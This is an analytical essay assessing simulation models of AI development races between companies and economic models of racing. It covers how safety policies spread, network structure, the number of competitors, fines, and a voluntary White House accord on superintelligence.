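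Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company for internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

Gan adds that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Their text also leaves open the possibility of turning the accord's steps into law later.

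An agent that follows the Fermi rule only compares its current payoff with someone else's, so it can't propose rules, anticipate a competitor's response or prepare for a law. In two different accounts of regulation, companies do look ahead. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, an economic modeller quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he is dean, suggests that companies may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to cut corners. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

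These events are limited evidence about how companies choose their safety policies. A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown, and the accord leaves every company free to go as fast as it likes. Several leaders endorsed a competitor's position within weeks, which looks a little like imitation, though nobody had yet earned more by taking that position.

Cimpeanu and colleagues defend the Fermi rule by pointing out that different values of β can represent many kinds of behaviour, including some measured in people. But β only controls how reliably agents copy more successful ones, so no value of β lets them plan ahead.

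Foresight matters in some games but not in others. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a developer that plans ahead also chooses to be unsafe. In a stag hunt, developers who all start unsafe could agree to become safe on the same day, but if they only copied each other, they might stay unsafe for thousands of generations. The simulations therefore probably underestimate what negotiation can achieve in stag hunts.

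### Hundreds of developers or a handful?

The simulated populations have between 100 and 1,024 members, while Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one AI race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, also finds meaningful concentration among the companies that supply AI infrastructure and those that build the models.

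Having few developers adds random noise and also changes which behaviour spreads by copying. If there are only two developers, each can copy only the other. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one usually earns more from the race, so the safe one becomes unsafe too, even if both then earn less than two safe developers would. The amount two safe developers would earn doesn't affect the outcome, because they have no other developers to compare themselves with.

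The formula for fixation probabilities shows how large the effect is. In the early example with *s* = 1.5 and rare mutation, a population of 100 developers spends half its time safe when the probability of disaster is 0.77. That probability has to be 0.89 with three developers and 0.99 with two. Companies that planned ahead would care about their own earnings as well as their lead, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a small industry.

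Some of the researchers behind the race model write in The Conversation that there are hundreds of AI races. Some research centres compete to produce AI for digital marketing, and others to combine AI with military hardware. This is a fair defence of using the model for ordinary product markets. A company that sells marketing software may have many competitors, and if its product fails, it may bear much of the loss itself.

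But a large company may take part in dozens of races, and each race may have only a few serious competitors, so hundreds of races don't amount to one population of hundreds of developers. The simulations also give every link the same prize, risk and speed advantage, which can't be right for both marketing software and weapons. A safety policy that benefits a developer in one of those markets may not do so in the other.

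The same article also treats short and long races as separate, since it recommends different rules for each. If they are separate, each race needs its own simulation with its own number of competitors. That number is small for the race to build the most capable AI models.

### Who competes with whom?

Cimpeanu and colleagues justify unequal networks by citing research on collaboration between companies and co-authorship between scientists, both of which form highly unequal networks. But collaborating is different from competing, and neither implies that developers copy each other's safety policies. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like.

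AI companies are also tied to each other in several ways. CNAS warns that vertical integration and circular financing could increase concentration. In circular financing, a supplier might invest in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. This gives the supplier a stake in the customer's success, whereas a link in the simulation means that one developer's win is the other's loss. Nvidia signed the White House accord alongside companies that develop AI models, but it also sells chips to AI developers, and selling to a developer is different from racing against it.

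If a few companies all compete for the same breakthrough, each is linked to all the others. This is the well-mixed case, where the race game has none of the protection that hubs provide. With six companies, for example, none can have more than five links, so the network can't be scale-free in any meaningful sense.

Unequal networks are more plausible across many product markets, but their benefit depends on adding up the prizes from separate races. It largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged payoffs instead. The simulations also assume that a single network describes which companies compete, how much each earns from each market, and whose safety practices each later adopts. Testing this assumption would require data on all three for the same companies.

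Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that a regulator could act without knowing the exact risk or length of the race, because committing a small number of well-connected developers to safety helps in nearly all the cases they tested. But the regulator would still need to know which developers are well connected, and the policy does little in a well-mixed population. Their advice that regulators investigate the real network before deciding whether to intervene is better supported.

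### Does the structure stay fixed?

A fixed network is a reasonable approximation if safety policies change much faster than the list of competitors. But the simulations cover a very long time. Each developer gets about one chance per generation to change its strategy, and Cimpeanu and colleagues ran their scale-free networks for 10,000 generations. If a company reviewed its safety policy once a month, that would take more than 800 years, and even the 1,000 generations on the grid would take 83 years.

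Many runs settle much sooner, but hubs on scale-free networks can take thousands of generations to switch. By contrast, in Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A company that reviewed its policy monthly would have 18 chances in that time to copy another developer's policy.

Mergers could also change which strategy spreads. In the early example with *p_r* = 0.5, a safe hub with 20 safe followers and a link to an unsafe hub earns 1,022. An unsafe hub with 15 unsafe followers earns 649, so it would copy the safe hub. If two such unsafe hubs merged and kept all their followers, the new company would earn 1,223, and the safe hub would copy it instead.

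The simulations also assume that races keep happening. A developer wins a prize, others see how much it earned, and they adopt its strategy for the next race. If the first company to build a certain kind of AI gains a permanent advantage, its competitors won't have a comparable race in which to use what they learned.

Cimpeanu and colleagues leave links that change over time to later research. Han and colleagues mention two further possibilities that their model leaves out. Exposure of unsafe conduct might lengthen a race, and reaching human-level general AI might require the results of several races of different lengths.

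### Models with a few companies that plan ahead

Economists have modelled AI races in which each company chooses what is best for itself, taking its competitors' behaviour into account. These models do not use a large population, a network or copying. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change speed at any time.

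| Model | Developers | What each one chooses | Who loses in a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race game | Many, usually meeting in pairs | Safe or unsafe | The unsafe developer |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | A safety level, once | Everyone |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Everyone |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | A speed at every moment | Both |
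| Gan | Usually three | A fixed share of computing power for capability research | Everyone |

In the AI race game, a developer can protect itself completely by being safe, but in the economic models, a careful company can still lose everything because of a reckless competitor. This shared risk changes the incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical market size, companies keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

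In these models, more competitors generally make a race more dangerous, as Han and colleagues also found. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because, in their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only low-ability teams take risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams.

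The economic models differ on how competitors respond when one company slows down. UChicago Harris reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down too if one company credibly commits to a slower, safer approach. In Gan's model, if one company slows down a little, competitors also slow down only if the commercial prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps anyway, and otherwise they speed up.

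In one of Gan's examples, a company cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, while its two competitors cut theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut as the first company, it would fall to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. A committed hub on a scale-free network can achieve much more, because its neighbours copy it when they see how much it earns from its many races.

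The models also have opposite implications for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about ability tends to increase the danger. With two teams, and μ and *e* equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 0.50 when nobody knows any team's ability and 0.67 when everyone knows everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its competitor notices and responds.

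The difference arises because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once, so they can't use information to respond to a broken agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about timing seems more realistic for a race that lasts for years. Gan also finds a benefit from openness. If every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could gain a lead, and companies would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some results private, which would restore part of the incentive to race.

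Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to capturing the different games within the AI race. It assumes that safety knowledge advances at a constant speed and that disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, only restraint is an equilibrium.

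Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, safety advances at half the companies' top speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If the companies start level with safety and the yearly risk exceeds about 5%, keeping pace with safety is more profitable for them than racing.

In the simulated early AI race, an unsafe population can persist at any disaster probability short of certainty, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one earns almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that pauses keeps earning money, and its competitor also has a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin both. Whether developers start out safe therefore matters less than the simulations suggest, provided that companies plan ahead and share the danger.

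These models don't need the premises about copying, large numbers and fixed networks, but their payoffs are as uncertain as those in the simulations. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses the strength of competition that produces this figure. So the resulting 18-month race, which a common rule would stretch to 69 months, is only illustrative. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, competition for the prize explains on average 44% of the extra risk from racing, down from 65%.

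### What simulations can be used for

A simulation doesn't need realistic numbers to show that an effect can follow from certain assumptions. The AI race game, for example, shows that competition can make developers unsafe even when all of them would earn more by being safe, and that a few well-connected developers can sometimes prevent this.

Simulations can also refute general claims, since one counterexample is enough. The runs with averaged payoffs refute the claim that unequal networks always make developers much safer, and the cases of over-regulation refute the claim that stronger sanctions always leave developers better off. A regulator who relies on either claim has to explain why the real industry differs from the counterexample.

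Another use is to find which unknown most deserves research. The following table shows the fine needed for safe development to earn more than unsafe development in a large, well-mixed population where half the developers are safe. It starts from the early example with *s* = 1.5 and *p_r* = 0.5 and changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the total fine over an unsafe race of 67 rounds.

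| Assumption changed | Fine per round | Total as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 20% |
| Cost of safety doubles | 31.5 | 21% |
| Disaster probability is 0.4 | 41.9 | 28% |
| Disaster probability is 0.6 | 19.1 | 13% |
| Loser keeps a quarter of the prize | 8.7 | 6% |

Doubling the cost of safety hardly changes the fine, but letting the loser keep a quarter of the prize cuts the fine by more than two thirds. Researchers who want to apply the early race to a real market should therefore study what happens to companies that come second before trying to measure the cost of safety more precisely.

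The same table shows why a regulator shouldn't take the size of a fine from the model. The required fine varies almost fivefold under plausible assumptions, even with the copying rule and the number of developers held fixed. Converting it into money would also require an estimate of the real prize, since the simulations use an arbitrary value of 10,000.

Forecasts of compliance are no better founded. An average of 70% of developers acting safely across simulated runs may not describe any single run, and that share is impossible in an industry with three leading companies. Han, Leibo and colleagues suggest calibrating evolutionary models of people and AI systems with experiments and field data, and Fernández Domingos and Han want longer races that include institutional interventions. To forecast compliance, researchers would also need to record how real companies changed their safety policies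 after a new rule, and check whether a model fitted to earlier cases could have predicted those changes.
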